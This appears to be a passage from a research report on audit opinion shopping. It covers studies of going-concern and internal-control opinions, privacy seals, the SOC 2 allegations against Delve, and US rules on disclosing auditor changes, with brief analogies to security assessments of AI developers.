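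These 1,004 companies' opinions did not improve overall, as 462 had a going-concern opinion before switching and 474 had one afterwards. Among companies that started with a going-concern opinion, 18 per cent of the shoppers got a clean one from the new auditor, about the same as the 17 per cent of companies that switched for other reasons. Choi and colleagues report a wider gap, 8.3 per cent against 1.1 per cent, but those are percentages of all the companies in each group, and a much larger share of the shoppers started with a going-concern opinion. The case that shopping worked therefore rests on the model's prediction that the shoppers would have received worse opinions if they had kept their auditors.

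Choi and colleagues also measured the quality of the accounts after the switch. One measure uses accruals, the part of a company's profit that does not match cash received or paid during the year, such as a sale on credit. They estimated how large a company's accruals should be, given its sales and equipment, and treated the remainder as a sign of how much freedom managers had taken with the accounts. With other characteristics held at their averages, this remainder was 8.9 per cent of the previous year's assets for shoppers and 4.0 per cent for companies that had switched for other reasons. Shoppers were also more likely to have to correct their accounts later, usually by reducing their reported profit.

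These differences are substantial, but the shoppers were in worse financial health before they switched. Almost half already had a going-concern opinion, compared with 6 per cent of the others, and struggling companies tend to have messier accounts. The researchers controlled for size, debt, losses and cash flow, and repeated the test on companies in financial distress and on pairs of similar companies. The difference in accruals persisted, so it is less likely to be just a side effect of distress.

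The evidence on fees is weaker. Shoppers paid their new auditors about 6 per cent more than other switching companies did, or 13 per cent more when the researchers left out companies that had kept their auditors. When they compared matched companies, the difference was not statistically significant in one test and only weakly significant in another. Choi and colleagues interpreted the higher fees as a reward for compliance, because a new auditor has little reason to compromise its independence for an ordinary fee. They rejected extra work as an explanation, since the quality of the accounts had fallen. An auditor might also charge more for a riskier client.

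### Distressed companies and missed bankruptcies

The same four researchers published a revised study, *Opinion shopping to avoid going concern audit opinion and subsequent audit quality* (Chung, Sonu and colleagues, 2019). This version covered only companies in distress, meaning those with a loss or negative cash flow from operations. It counted companies that had shopped for an opinion by keeping their auditor as well as those that had done so by switching. The published article's summary does not mention higher fees.

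The main figures come from the American Accounting Association's *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019), which covers 11,628 company-years. The researchers classed 57 per cent of the companies as shoppers. Of these, 16 per cent received going-concern opinions, compared with 28 per cent of the rest. Among the 142 companies in the sample that filed for bankruptcy, 45 per cent of the shoppers had received a clean opinion beforehand, compared with 19 per cent of the non-shoppers.

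The researchers counted a distressed company as a shopper if it made the choice, staying or switching, that their model predicted would give it better odds. Many companies will make that choice by accident, so the 57 per cent figure does not show how many set out to find a lenient auditor. Suppose that 92 per cent of companies keep their auditor out of habit, that the other 8 per cent switch for unrelated reasons, and that staying offers better odds to 58 per cent of each group. About 57 per cent of all companies would then count as shoppers, although none of them had considered the opinion when choosing.

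The bankruptcy figures are more informative because neither the auditor nor the model can alter whether a company went bankrupt. Missed warnings are common. Desai, Kidwell and colleagues (2024), in *Do publicly traded companies engage in opinion shopping*, cite research in which only about half of US public companies that went bankrupt had first received a going-concern opinion. The gap between 45 and 19 per cent is still large. Part of it may arise because companies that kept their auditor after a going-concern opinion tend to count as non-shoppers, and those auditors usually repeat the warning. The simple percentages don't separate this effect from leniency.

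Chung and colleagues found that the harm was concentrated among companies that switched. Those that shopped by staying had no more restatements than non-shoppers. The researchers' explanation is that a new auditor has not yet recovered its start-up costs and so has more to lose from an early dismissal, in line with the theory of quasi-rents. The result would also make sense if most of the companies classified as shopping by staying were not shopping.

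Smaller audit firms seem to have taken on more of the companies that switch auditors to shop for opinions. According to the American Accounting Association, the firms that accepted the most of these companies tended to be outside the four largest, and they did poorer work for their other clients too. Desai and colleagues studied distressed US companies from 2004 to 2015 and found that shopping after a going-concern opinion was more common among those that moved to a smaller firm. This fits DeAngelo's argument about audit firm size.

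The reforms may have reduced opinion shopping for a time. Chung and colleagues found that it fell sharply between 2004 and 2006, soon after Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to regulate auditors, and then returned to its earlier level.

### Shopping for favourable estimates

Accruals are an imprecise measure because they combine all of a company's accounting choices, and researchers have to guess their normal level. In the ECGI paper on compliant auditors, DeFond, Zhang and Zhao looked instead at changes in accounting estimates, such as the assumed life of a machine. Companies have to disclose the reason for each change and its exact effect on profit.

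The three researchers collected these disclosures for 1,528 US companies that changed auditors at least once between 2004 and 2015, 1,809 switches in all. They compared the three years before each switch with the three years after. In any one year before a switch, 2.0 per cent of companies chose to change an estimate in a way that raised profit. In any one year after, about 4.5 per cent did, and the average effect on profit also more than doubled.

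They then checked whether companies with new auditors were revising everything. Changes that reduced profit, or that an outside event such as a court settlement had forced on the company, did not become more common. If the companies had been generally tidying their books, or the new auditors had just been taking a fresh look, these changes should have become more common too.

Companies that raised their profits in this way after a switch were more likely to have to reduce them later in a restatement, and they had worse share performance and fewer going-concern opinions. Such profit-raising changes were more common among companies that had switched in the last quarter of the year or had reported a disagreement with the previous auditor. Companies tended to move to auditors whose other clients made more of these changes, whereas Chow and Rice had found no systematic move towards lenient firms.

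DeFond and his co-authors could not tell whether the new auditors knew that the companies were shopping for opinions. A new auditor knows the business less well, so a manager may persuade it to accept an estimate that the previous auditor would have rejected. *Management Science* has since published what appears to be a later version of the study, under a title that begins *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Auditors*.

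The rate more than doubled, from 2.0 to 4.5 per cent, but about 95 per cent of company-years after a switch contained no such change. Managers can also make their accounts look better in ways that this measure doesn't cover.

### Changing the partner or the office

A company can sometimes get a different auditor without leaving its audit firm, by persuading the firm to replace the partner in charge. Arthur Andersen, for example, took an accounting specialist, Carl Bass, off the Enron account under pressure from Enron's managers after he questioned some of the company's accounting. Outsiders rarely hear of such changes, but in China the partners sign the audit report, so researchers can track them by name.

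*Do Audit Clients Successfully Engage in Opinion Shopping?* applied Lennox's method to changes of audit partner, using 11,919 observations of Chinese companies from 1998 to 2012. Companies succeeded in getting better opinions this way, and those that did had lower-quality earnings. The researchers also compared the partners' records on other audits. Where an opinion had improved after a change, the incoming partner was significantly more inclined to issue clean opinions than the outgoing one.

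China may be unusually favourable to this kind of shopping. The researchers chose it partly because audit firms there faced little risk of being sued, competed fiercely for clients and had weak internal checks on their partners' work. *Opinion-shopping* (Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues, 2022) found that companies in Spain obtained better opinions by changing audit firms, but found no evidence that they did so by changing partners. A firm with strong central control may refuse to replace a partner, or may appoint a successor who is just as strict.

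Chen and colleagues studied moves between US offices of the same audit firm from 2000 to 2017 and found that companies also avoided going-concern opinions this way. Yet the successful shoppers later had better earnings quality than the unsuccessful ones, and they tended to choose offices that issued few false alarms. An earlier version, *Same-Firm Audit Office Switches, Opinion Shopping and Earnings Quality*, found a stronger effect for moves to larger offices and to specialists in the client's industry. Many of these companies were therefore probably looking for an auditor who understood them better.

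### A different view or a weaker auditor

Choi and colleagues distinguish between switching auditors to get a different view and switching to get a less independent one. Later outcomes can help test which explanation is right. If the old auditors were too pessimistic, companies that left them should usually survive, and their accounts should rarely need correcting. More bankruptcies after clean opinions, and more corrected accounts, would be expected if the companies wanted auditors who would give in to them.

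By this test, moves between offices look mostly benign, and changes of partner in China look harmful. Changes of audit firm in the United States also look harmful on average, judging by the restatements and missed bankruptcies, though some of those companies must have had a legitimate complaint. Moving between offices may gain a company less leniency because the firm still faces lawsuits and damage to its reputation if any of its offices signs a bad opinion. That would not explain the Chinese results by itself, but lawsuits were less of a threat there.

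A new auditor can be independent and still miss problems in a company's accounts because it doesn't know the company well. Lennox (1998), in *Bankruptcy, Auditor Switching and Audit Failure*, studied UK companies between 1987 and 1994 and found that managers switched auditors to avoid qualified reports. The switches also made audit reports less accurate, because new auditors knew less about their clients than established ones. Lennox concluded that switching by managers was not necessarily against investors' interests. Investors who relied on a clean opinion shortly before a bankruptcy would lose money whether the auditor lacked independence or experience with the client, but stricter independence rules would do little to prevent mistakes caused by inexperience.

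### What the model cannot see

All studies that use Lennox's method share a weakness because they infer what would have happened to one company from what happened to others that looked similar. If companies that switch auditors differ from those that stay in some way the researcher can't measure, the researcher may mistake the effect of that difference for an effect of the new auditor.

Suppose every auditor is equally strict. Each gives a clean opinion to 90 per cent of companies that have recovered from their troubles and 10 per cent of those that have not. Take 200 companies that received a going-concern opinion last year, of which 100 stay with their auditor and 100 switch. Ten of those that stay and 20 of those that switch have recovered after winning large contracts that don't yet appear in their accounts. The old auditors will issue 18 clean opinions and the new ones 26. A researcher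 who doesn't know about the contracts will conclude that switching raises the chance of a clean opinion by 8 percentage points, when it has no effect.

The bias can also go the other way. If companies that switch are hiding bad news, their new auditors will issue more modified opinions than the published accounts would predict, and the model will underestimate how much the companies gained by switching.

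Lennox looked for other motives in the notices companies filed when they dismissed an auditor. Only 163 of the 828 gave a reason, most often a wish for lower fees. Removing those companies lowered f only slightly, from 1.77 to 1.67. This is mildly reassuring about the second equation, but it doesn't address hidden differences in the companies' health, which affect the first. Choi and colleagues acknowledged that errors in classifying the switches could affect their findings, and that matching similar companies never completely solves the problem.

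The British, American, Chinese and Spanish studies all use this method and share its weakness, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had used different methods. The comparison of accounting estimates before and after a switch is stronger support because it doesn't require anyone to guess the opinion a departed auditor would have given. However, a company that intends to raise its reported profits may change auditors and estimates at the same time, and its old auditor might have accepted the new estimates too. To rule that out, a researcher would need to compare companies that chose to change auditors with companies that had to change for reasons unrelated to their accounts.

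## Are opinions on internal controls and security shopped for too?

US companies appear to shop for clean internal control opinions, and auditors who report weak controls tend to lose business. There is less evidence on security and privacy certificates, but one large comparison found that bad websites were more likely than good ones to have bought a well-known privacy seal.

### How auditors grade a weakness

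An auditor who finds a flaw in a company's controls has to decide how serious it is. The flaw is a material weakness if there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will miss a material error. If the company has not fixed a material weakness by the end of the year, the auditor must publish an adverse internal control opinion. The auditor reports a lesser flaw, called a significant deficiency, only to management and the audit committee.

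Suppose one employee can both add a supplier to the payment system and approve payments to it, and a manager reviews the payments every month. An auditor who trusts the monthly review may call this a significant deficiency, and investors will not hear of it. Another auditor, who thinks the manager barely looks at the payments, may call it a material weakness. Both views are defensible, so a company that expects its auditor to take the second view has reason to look for one who takes the first.

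A security assessor probably has even more discretion than an accountant. An accountant can compare the largest error that might slip through with the company's profits. Someone assessing the protection of model weights has to estimate what an unknown attacker could do with a gap, and has no similar figure to compare that estimate with.

Regulators have suspected auditors of being too lenient about internal controls. *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition* cites figures showing that reported material weaknesses fell from 629 in the first year after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to 141 in 2011. Better controls must explain some of that fall, but inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board found that in 15 per cent of audits over three years, the auditor had too little evidence to support its internal control opinion.

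### Evidence that companies shop for control opinions

In that paper, Newton, Persellin, Wang and Wilkins applied Lennox's two-stage method to internal control opinions, using 11,361 company-years from 2005 to 2011. One of the four largest audit firms had audited each company the year before, and each local market had at least three auditors. Companies dismissed their auditor in 322 cases, or 2.8 per cent. The researchers left out resignations. About 4 per cent of all opinions were adverse.

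Companies were more likely to dismiss their auditor when the model predicted that a new one would be less likely to issue an adverse opinion. An adverse opinion in one year made another much more likely in the next, but changing auditors removed about half of this effect.

Companies responded modestly to the prospect of a better opinion. If a company has a 2.8 per cent chance of dismissing its auditor when a change would not affect its opinion, the estimated chance rises to about 4.3 per cent when a new auditor would cut its risk of an adverse opinion by 20 percentage points. Few companies had that much to gain. For the average company, changing auditors would have raised the predicted risk by 2.5 points.

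Of the companies that switched, 197 went to another of the four largest audit firms, 90 to a mid-sized firm and 35 to a smaller one. Newton and colleagues measured the gain from switching in two ways, as a difference in probabilities and as a difference in the underlying scores. When they counted only switches among the four largest firms, the result based on probabilities was no longer significant. Lenient opinions may therefore be easier to find outside those firms.

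In the same paper, Newton and his co-authors found no shopping for going-concern opinions after 2002, whereas Choi and colleagues did. Sample size probably explains the disagreement. Only 91 company-years in Newton's sample followed a going-concern opinion, compared with 3,194 in Choi's, so Newton and his co-authors had little chance of detecting shopping. They suggested another explanation, that companies now care more about control opinions. Investors can often see financial distress coming from losses and missed debt payments, but they have few other ways to learn about weak controls. This reasoning applies more strongly to a developer's security, because outsiders know even less about it.

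Later corrections to a company's accounts can reveal some mistaken opinions on its controls. Between 2005 and 2012, only 22 per cent of restatements of annual accounts followed a report of a material weakness, according to research that Newton and colleagues cite. Their own sample included 1,124 company-years in which the accounts were wrong but nobody had disclosed a material weakness. They found signs of shopping in this group too, so shopping may explain some of the missing warnings. A mistaken security attestation may never come to light this way.

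Some companies respond to an adverse opinion by looking for a better auditor. *Auditor Realignments Accompanying Implementation of SOX 404 ICFR Reporting Requirements* (Ettredge, Heintz and colleagues, 2011) found that companies with adverse control opinions dismissed their auditors more often than companies with favourable ones, but were also more likely, when they switched, to choose one of the four largest firms or an industry specialist. Companies that want to repair their controls and companies that want to hide weaknesses in them may both switch auditors after an adverse opinion, and an average across them can conceal either group.

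### When shopping is more common

Newton and colleagues found more shopping where auditors competed closely for clients. Two of their three measures of competition compared an auditor's share of local audit fees with its nearest rival's, and the third measured how concentrated the fees were. When they used the difference in probabilities, they found shopping only in the more competitive half of markets on all three measures.

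That contrast overstates the difference. On one measure, roughly seven in ten dismissals were in the more competitive markets, so the test had less chance of detecting shopping in the others. When the researchers used the difference in scores, they found shopping in both halves. A test of all the markets together still mostly supported a link between shopping and competition, although it showed little sign of one among companies that stayed with the four largest firms.

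Regulators who encourage more firms to enter an assessment market may therefore make shopping easier, unless they also control how clients choose.

The timing of dismissals also suggests shopping. In a typical audit of controls, the auditor notes flaws in their design in the second quarter, tests how they work in the third and fourth, and settles on an opinion around or after year-end. A company that waits until it can predict a bad opinion, as Lennox suggested, will switch late. The sample had 237 dismissals in the first half of the year and 85 in the second. Using the difference in probabilities, the researchers found shopping in all nine tests of late dismissals and in none of the nine tests of early ones. Of the companies that switched late, 54 per cent moved to a mid-sized or smaller firm, compared with 33 per cent of those that switched early.

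A company that only wants a lower fee has little reason to change auditors halfway through an audit, so these results make the shopping explanation more convincing. An AI developer that commissions a voluntary assessment has no filing deadline, so it could switch even later, after reading the draft findings.

*Investor Sentiment and Audit Opinion Shopping* (Amin, Eshleman and Guo, 2021) applied Lennox's method to control opinions and found that companies also shop more when investors are optimistic. The increase was mainly among companies with few institutional shareholders, such as pension funds. More companies also moved from one of the four largest audit firms to a smaller one. Companies that shopped in optimistic periods had a higher risk of material restatements and paid higher audit fees. Investors also penalised shopping less in these periods. This fits Teoh's argument about investors'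 suspicions, which restrain companies less when investors are more trusting.

### What strict auditors lose

An auditor who reports a material weakness risks losing that client, and other companies may notice too. *Don't make me look bad* (Cowle and Rowe, 2019) examined how fast audit firms' local offices grew after issuing adverse opinions on internal controls, using data on 4,996 office-years from 2004 to 2016. It excluded clients that left after receiving an adverse opinion, so any remaining loss had to come from companies the office had not criticised.

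For each adverse opinion an office issued, its client growth over the next year was 2.2 percentage points lower and its fee growth was 6.1 points lower. The average office had 13 clients, so it would have had about one client fewer for every three or four adverse opinions. In the published version of the study, the losses were 2.8 per cent for clients and 4.2 per cent for fees, according to Colorado State University's *Auditors’ leniency may be tied to firm growth, research suggests*.

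Growth slowed more when the criticised client was large or the weakness was serious, and the effect disappeared after two years. Rowe told CFO Dive that "word gets around", and the slowdown came mostly from a failure to attract new clients.

Cowle and Rowe also looked at companies with clean opinions that left an office which had given other clients adverse opinions. The offices they moved to had issued proportionally fewer adverse opinions than the ones they left. This is weak evidence that the companies were looking for leniency, because about three-quarters of office-years had no adverse opinions, so a company choosing a new office at random would usually have ended up at one with a milder record.

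The slower growth itself is harder to dismiss. It persisted when the researchers compared each office with its own record in other years, so lasting differences in the quality of offices' staff or clients are unlikely to explain it. But an office that has just dealt with a material weakness might also have less time to look for new business, which would slow its growth even if no client avoided it.

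Among auditors of insurers, by contrast, lenient offices tended to gain market share afterwards, according to *Are auditors rewarded for low audit quality?* (Ege and Stuber, 2022). Insurers disclose how their past estimates of losses turned out, so Ege and Stuber could identify offices that had plausibly let a client use its estimates to turn a loss into a reported profit.

Issuing an adverse opinion on internal controls can also harm an individual auditor's career. Bakke, Cowle and colleagues (2025), in *What Happens to Partners Who Issue Adverse Internal Control Opinions?*, found that audit firms were more likely to reassign partners who had issued such an opinion in the previous year. These partners then had less prestigious clients who paid lower fees, and the effect lasted at least three years. It was stronger when the criticised client was important to the local office, and at firms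 outside the four largest. According to Thomson Reuters' *Study Finds Negative Impact on Audit Partners*, an earlier draft also found the greatest consequences where the opinion was likely to be more subjective.

Partners who took over a client with an adverse opinion and issued another suffered no such consequences. The firms therefore seem to have reacted to partners issuing a client's first adverse opinion rather than to their having a client with weak controls.

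Company auditors also face pressure to be strict. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects their work on controls and can sanction firms and individuals, and a poor inspection can hurt an auditor's pay and promotion prospects, as *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* explains. Control opinions are also public, so a strict auditor can show investors that it is willing to criticise clients. If an assessor refuses to sign a confidential attestation, developers may come to see it as strict, but the public won't learn of the refusal. The assessor would then lose business without gaining readers' trust.

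### Privacy seals on websites

In the late 1990s, organisations began selling privacy seals that websites could display to reassure visitors. The best known was TRUSTe, which charged up to $7,999 a year. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) tested whether sites with a seal were more trustworthy than sites without one.

The ratings came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software tested websites automatically. It entered a different email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed the programs it found on separate virtual computers and scanned them for spyware. Edelman matched the results for about half a million of the most popular sites with the seal providers' membership lists.

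| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 (5.4%) |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 (2.5%) |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 (1.0%) |
| Without a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 (2.5%) |

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely than untrustworthy ones to have it. About 17 in 10,000 trustworthy sites had a TRUSTe seal, compared with 38 in 10,000 untrustworthy ones. A visitor who saw the seal should therefore have cut their estimate of the odds that the site was trustworthy by more than half.

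Edelman attributed this to adverse selection, in which the participants with the most to hide are the most eager to take part. TRUSTe relied heavily on applicants' own assessments, so an untrustworthy site could easily get a seal, and it had much to gain from one. The data don't show whether any site had first failed another certifier's review, so they are evidence of adverse selection but not of opinion shopping in the strict sense.

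The TRUSTe sites still did worse, though by a smaller margin, when Edelman compared only sites with features such as sign-up forms and downloads. This comparison responds to the most obvious objection, that sites with seals tended to be complicated businesses and that a site with these features can fail more tests than a simple page. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. That role is a reason for some caution, since the results depend on the company's ratings.

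When an earlier version of the study appeared in 2006, TRUSTe (2006) rejected its conclusion. It said that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. It also argued that SiteAdvisor sometimes erred on the side of calling sites untrustworthy. TRUSTe said that two of the four certified sites Edelman had singled out were no longer in the programme and that a third had been on its customer list by mistake.

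The failure rate doesn't refute the finding, because a certifier can turn away many bad applicants and still approve a group of sites that is less trustworthy than the web as a whole. If all 12 rejected sites in every 100 applicants were untrustworthy, along with 5.4 per cent of the other 88, then about 17 of the 100 applicants were untrustworthy, far above the usual rate. TRUSTe's point about required changes is stronger, because certification may improve a site even if the seal is a poor guide for visitors.

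Part of the dispute was about scope. TRUSTe's rules covered what a site disclosed about its use of personal data, so a site could follow the rules and still send people hundreds of emails a week. TRUSTe also acknowledged that its website rules did not cover some problems with software. Edelman thought visitors took the seal as a sign of good business practice in general. Readers could similarly misunderstand a short letter about an AI developer's security if it covers only some systems or some kinds of attacker.

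BBBOnLine, run by the Better Business Bureau, checked applicants more thoroughly. Only three of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected at the usual rate, but the difference was not statistically significant. Its reviews were slow and few sites joined. It later closed its privacy seal to new applicants, while the laxer scheme continued.

TRUSTe's membership also seems to have worsened over time. None of its 28 members in January 1998 counted as untrustworthy, but 1.8 per cent of its members in January 2000 did, and 3.4 per cent in January 2006. (The 5.4 per cent in the table covers only popular sites.) This trend is approximate because Edelman had to judge the early members by their later behaviour. He suggested that good early members gave the seal a reputation that worse sites could then benefit from, because visitors were slow to learn that standards had slipped.

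### SOC 2 reports and the allegations against Delve

According to Underhill's *SOC 2 Compliance Is Reshaping Enterprise Procurement* (2026), business customers increasingly use SOC 2 reports to judge a supplier's security before they buy. The supplier chooses and pays the accountant who examines it, and does not have to announce a change of accountant the way a US public company must announce a change of auditor. Researchers therefore cannot repeat Newton and colleagues' study for SOC 2 reports, and most of what is known about opinion shopping in this market comes from individual cases.

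The most prominent recent case is still unproven. In March 2026, an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up that sells software for meeting security standards, of fabricating evidence for its customers' SOC 2 reports and their certificates under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the whistleblower also alleged that Delve had sent customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper checks.

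Delve denied the claims, saying that it did not issue the reports and that independent auditors were responsible for the final opinions. It also denied supplying customers with pre-filled evidence and said the material was standard templates. The accuser had pointed to near-identical reports as well, and Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve attributed the similarity to templates. This could plausibly explain the similar wording, because suppliers with similar systems may describe them in similar terms. But only the auditors' working papers could show whether they tested the controls.

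If the allegations are true, the customers need not have been shopping for lenient auditors themselves. A small company might have thought it was buying a quick route to a genuine report, while the intermediary chose a lenient auditor for it. An intermediary that supplies an audit firm with many clients also has more power over the firm than any one client does. An auditor who fails a single company normally risks losing one fee, but an auditor who displeases the intermediary could lose the fees of all the clients it supplies. DeAngelo's argument that an auditor with many clients can be strict with each of them fails when the same intermediary can take those clients elsewhere.

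## Does mandatory disclosure of auditor changes deter opinion shopping?

Since 1974, the United States has required companies to report the departure of an auditor. The rule makes some switches expensive, because share prices fall when a company reveals that its former auditor had given it a serious warning. But the rule has not ended opinion shopping, which Lennox detected among US companies in the 1990s, and nobody has measured how much more opinion shopping there would be without the rule.

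### What a US company has to report

A public company must report a change of auditor within four business days under Item 4.01 of Form 8-K, the form for news that can't wait until the next quarterly or annual report. Item 304 of Regulation S-K, part of the SEC's rules on company filings, lists what the company must state. *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure*, a checklist from the law firm Cooley, allows no exceptions to the four-day deadline, even when the annual report is due within days. A company that has not yet chosen a new auditor must file again when it does, according to Perkins Coie's *Auditors*.

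| Subject | What the company must state |
|---|---|
| Departure | Whether it dismissed the auditor, or the auditor resigned or declined to stand for re-election |
| Past opinions | Whether the auditor gave a modified opinion on the accounts for either of the last two years |
| Approval | Whether the audit committee or the board approved the change |
| Disagreements | Any serious dispute with the auditor, or that there was none |
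| Reportable events | Any of four kinds of warning from the auditor |
| Consultations | Any advice it sought from the new auditor on specific accounting questions before hiring it |

A company must disclose disagreements with its departing auditor and reportable events if they occurred in the last two financial years or the months since. In guidance on Item 304, the SEC (2011) explained that those months run to the day the auditor leaves, not to the end of the latest quarter.

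Many arguments between a company and its auditor don't count as disagreements under the rule. The 1988 text, which Rietberg quotes, covers disputes about accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit. A dispute counts only if it reached the people responsible for the accounts and the audit report, and was serious enough for the auditor to mention in its report if left unresolved. It still counts if the two sides resolved it. The company must also disclose whether the audit committee discussed the matter with the auditor, and whether the company has authorised the auditor to answer the successor's questions in full. If it has restricted those answers, it must explain how and why.

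Reportable events are warnings that a company has to disclose even if it agreed with them. The auditor may have told the company that:

- it lacked the internal controls needed to produce reliable accounts;
- the auditor could no longer rely on what management told it, or did not want its name associated with the accounts;
- the auditor needed to expand its work considerably, and the results might cast doubt on past or future accounts;
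- the auditor had information that would prevent a clean opinion, and the matter was still unresolved when it left.

A material weakness in internal controls counts as the first kind of event, even if the company has since fixed it. A significant deficiency does not, according to the SEC's guidance, but it may lead to a reportable event if the auditor had to expand its work because of it. If there were no disagreements, the company must say so, but it doesn't have to say that there were no reportable events.

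A filing is short when the company has no consultations with its new auditor to report. PLI, a legal education provider, reproduces an example from 2008. The company reported that its audit committee had engaged PricewaterhouseCoopers on 8 September and that it had not consulted the firm about any of the listed matters over the previous two years or since.

### The former auditor's letter

The company writes the filing, but the former auditor can contradict it. The company must ask the auditor for a letter saying whether the auditor agrees with the company's account, and must disclose if the auditor refuses to write one (SEC, 2008). The letter may follow the filing by up to ten business days, according to *Item 4.01 Content Requirements of SEC Form 8-K Filings*.

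This check would fail if the company never filed the form. In March 1988, the SEC and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the accountants' professional body, discussed whether former auditors should notify the SEC directly (SEC, 1988). Coulson wanted them to do so when they knew the form or the letter was overdue. Today an audit firm must tell the SEC directly if a former client has not reported the change on time, so a company would need its old auditor's cooperation to keep a switch secret.

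US auditing standards also require the incoming auditor to get the client's permission to speak to the previous auditor before accepting the work. It must then ask about management's honesty, disagreements over accounting, and why the previous auditor thinks the company is changing auditors. If the client refuses permission, the incoming auditor must consider what the refusal implies.

These conversations did not always happen. Seamons (1974) recorded in an internal SEC memorandum, *Disclosure of Auditor-Client Relationships*, that "Sandy", evidently the chief accountant Sandy Burton, had tried to discuss such cases with former auditors, who refused. The profession's code once required a firm to consult a company's existing auditor before giving the company an opinion on a disputed question. Rietberg cites a complaint that this covered even a casual question at a cocktail party. A committee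 of the professional body concluded that the rule no longer influenced accountants' behaviour, and the profession dropped it in 1988. By then the profession had adopted a narrower standard specifying what firms should check and document before advising another firm's client.

Under Britain's Companies Act 2006, an auditor leaving a listed company must give the company a written statement of its reasons. The company must send the statement to its shareholders or ask a court to excuse it from doing so. Unless the court intervenes, the auditor also sends a copy to the public register of companies. In the US, the company writes the first account, and the auditor comments on it, which it can do in one sentence of agreement. The US system is faster, however, and Lennox noted in 2002 that British companies did not have to notify the London Stock Exchange when they changed auditors.

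### Overstock.com's dismissal of Grant Thornton

In Overstock's case, the most useful information came from the letter. The audit committee dismissed Grant Thornton in November 2009, so the answers on departure and approval would have looked unremarkable. The answer about past opinions could not show Grant Thornton's view, because the firm had never issued an audit opinion on Overstock's accounts.

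The dispute over the $785,000 overpayment was more revealing. An investor who read only Overstock's explanation might have concluded that the auditor had simply changed its mind. In its letter, Grant Thornton disputed that explanation and disclosed that other possible problems were unresolved. The fourth kind of reportable event is meant to cover unresolved problems like these.

The item on consultations is relevant to Grant Thornton's own appointment in March 2009. Overstock's chief executive later said the firm had been comfortable with the company's past accounting before it took the engagement. If Overstock had asked the firm about a specific accounting question before hiring it, Overstock should have disclosed the consultation at the time of hiring. A general expression of comfort might not have required disclosure.

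Disclosure gave KPMG, the next auditor, a public list of matters to investigate, which would have made it harder for KPMG to sign a lenient opinion and later claim not to have known about them. Disclosure did not, however, prevent the dismissal or establish who was right.

### How the SEC built the rule

Before 1974, a company had to file a report only when it engaged a new auditor. The SEC then made resignations and dismissals reportable too, and asked companies to describe all disagreements, including those they had settled. According to Seamons, the proposals behind this change were meant to give auditors more leverage over management.

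One of those proposals would have directly reduced the benefit of opinion shopping. It would have required a company that changed auditors after a reported disagreement to show in a footnote how similar transactions would look under the old auditor's preferred method. Burton believed that companies usually made such changes because they wanted the new auditor's lower standard. With the footnote, they would have had to publish figures under the stricter method anyway. Seamons worried that two sets of figures might confuse investors.

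The SEC weakened its rule on disclosing disagreements with auditors in 1976. Companies then had to disclose a previously reported disagreement only if the new auditor had accepted an approach the old one had rejected. By 1978 the SEC was complaining that the quality of reporting had seriously deteriorated. Some companies had reported no disagreements even though their former auditors' letters described them.

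In 1985 the SEC asked for comments on three stronger versions of its disclosure rules. The strictest would have made a company disclose every request for another accountant's opinion on an accounting issue, even if it kept its auditor. Most respondents opposed all three versions, and the strictest was the least popular. The rules that took effect in May 1988 broadened the definition of a disagreement and added reportable events and consultations with the incoming auditor to what companies had to disclose.

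The final version left out a proposal to disclose consultations with other accountants whose views differed from the new auditor's. As a result, a company that approached several firms today, as Broadview did in the 1980s, would have to disclose only its consultation with the firm it hired, and investors would not learn how many others had refused.

### What investors make of the disclosures

Early research on whether investors used these disclosures was inconclusive. Smith and Nichols (1982), in *A market test of investor reaction to disagreements*, then found that share prices fell significantly in the week companies disclosed a disagreement with a former auditor.

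Investors react to reportable events as well. Whisenant, Sankaraguruswamy and Raghunandan (2003), in *Market reactions to disclosure of reportable events*, examined 1,264 auditor changes between 1993 and 1996, of which 118 involved such an event. Abnormal returns, the part of a share's price movement that the wider market does not explain, averaged −2.75 per cent over the three days around the announcement and −5.53 per cent over seven days. The result held after they allowed for resignations and disagreements disclosed at the same time. Investors reacted more to doubts about the reliability of management or the accounts than to weak internal controls.

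A fall of this size could outweigh the benefit of opinion shopping. Suppose a modified opinion would reduce a company's share price by 10 per cent, and a new auditor would lower the chance of receiving one from 69 to 43 per cent, as in the example based on Lennox's estimates. The expected benefit of switching is then 26 per cent of 10 per cent, or 2.6 per cent of the share price. A company that expected to lose 2.75 per cent by disclosing a reportable event would do better to keep its auditor.

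The calculation exaggerates the deterrent, because investors might have learned some of the bad news anyway. It also applies only if there is something to disclose. A company that leaves before its auditor formally warns it keeps the full 2.6 per cent, so the rule gives companies a reason to leave early. But a company that leaves early knows less about the opinion it is trying to avoid, and the switches that researchers attribute to opinion shopping tend to come late in the year. Companies that switch late either accept the risk of disclosure or can tell what their auditor is likely to conclude before it formally warns them.

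The reasons companies give also seem to affect how far investors trust later accounts. *Market Response to Earnings Surprises Conditional on Reasons for an Auditor Change* covers 802 changes from 1991 to 1997. For each unit by which profits differed from expectations, a company's share price moved less if it had changed auditors over a disagreement or fees, and more if it had changed to get better service. Investors apparently regarded the first group's profits as less reliable. This makes the disclosures useful to investors, but it also gives companies a reason to cite only better service.

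### How often companies explain a change

Most companies give no reason for changing auditors. They have to explain a change only if there was a disagreement or in certain other limited circumstances, according to a petition to the SEC by the Council of Institutional Investors (2008), an association of pension funds. The petition cites counts by the advisory firm Glass Lewis, which found that companies gave no reason for 59 per cent of 1,451 changes in 2004 and 72 per cent of 1,430 in 2005. In 2006, 1,322 companies changed auditors, and over 1,000 of the changes were unexplained, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Tell the Public Why the Auditor Split* (2007).

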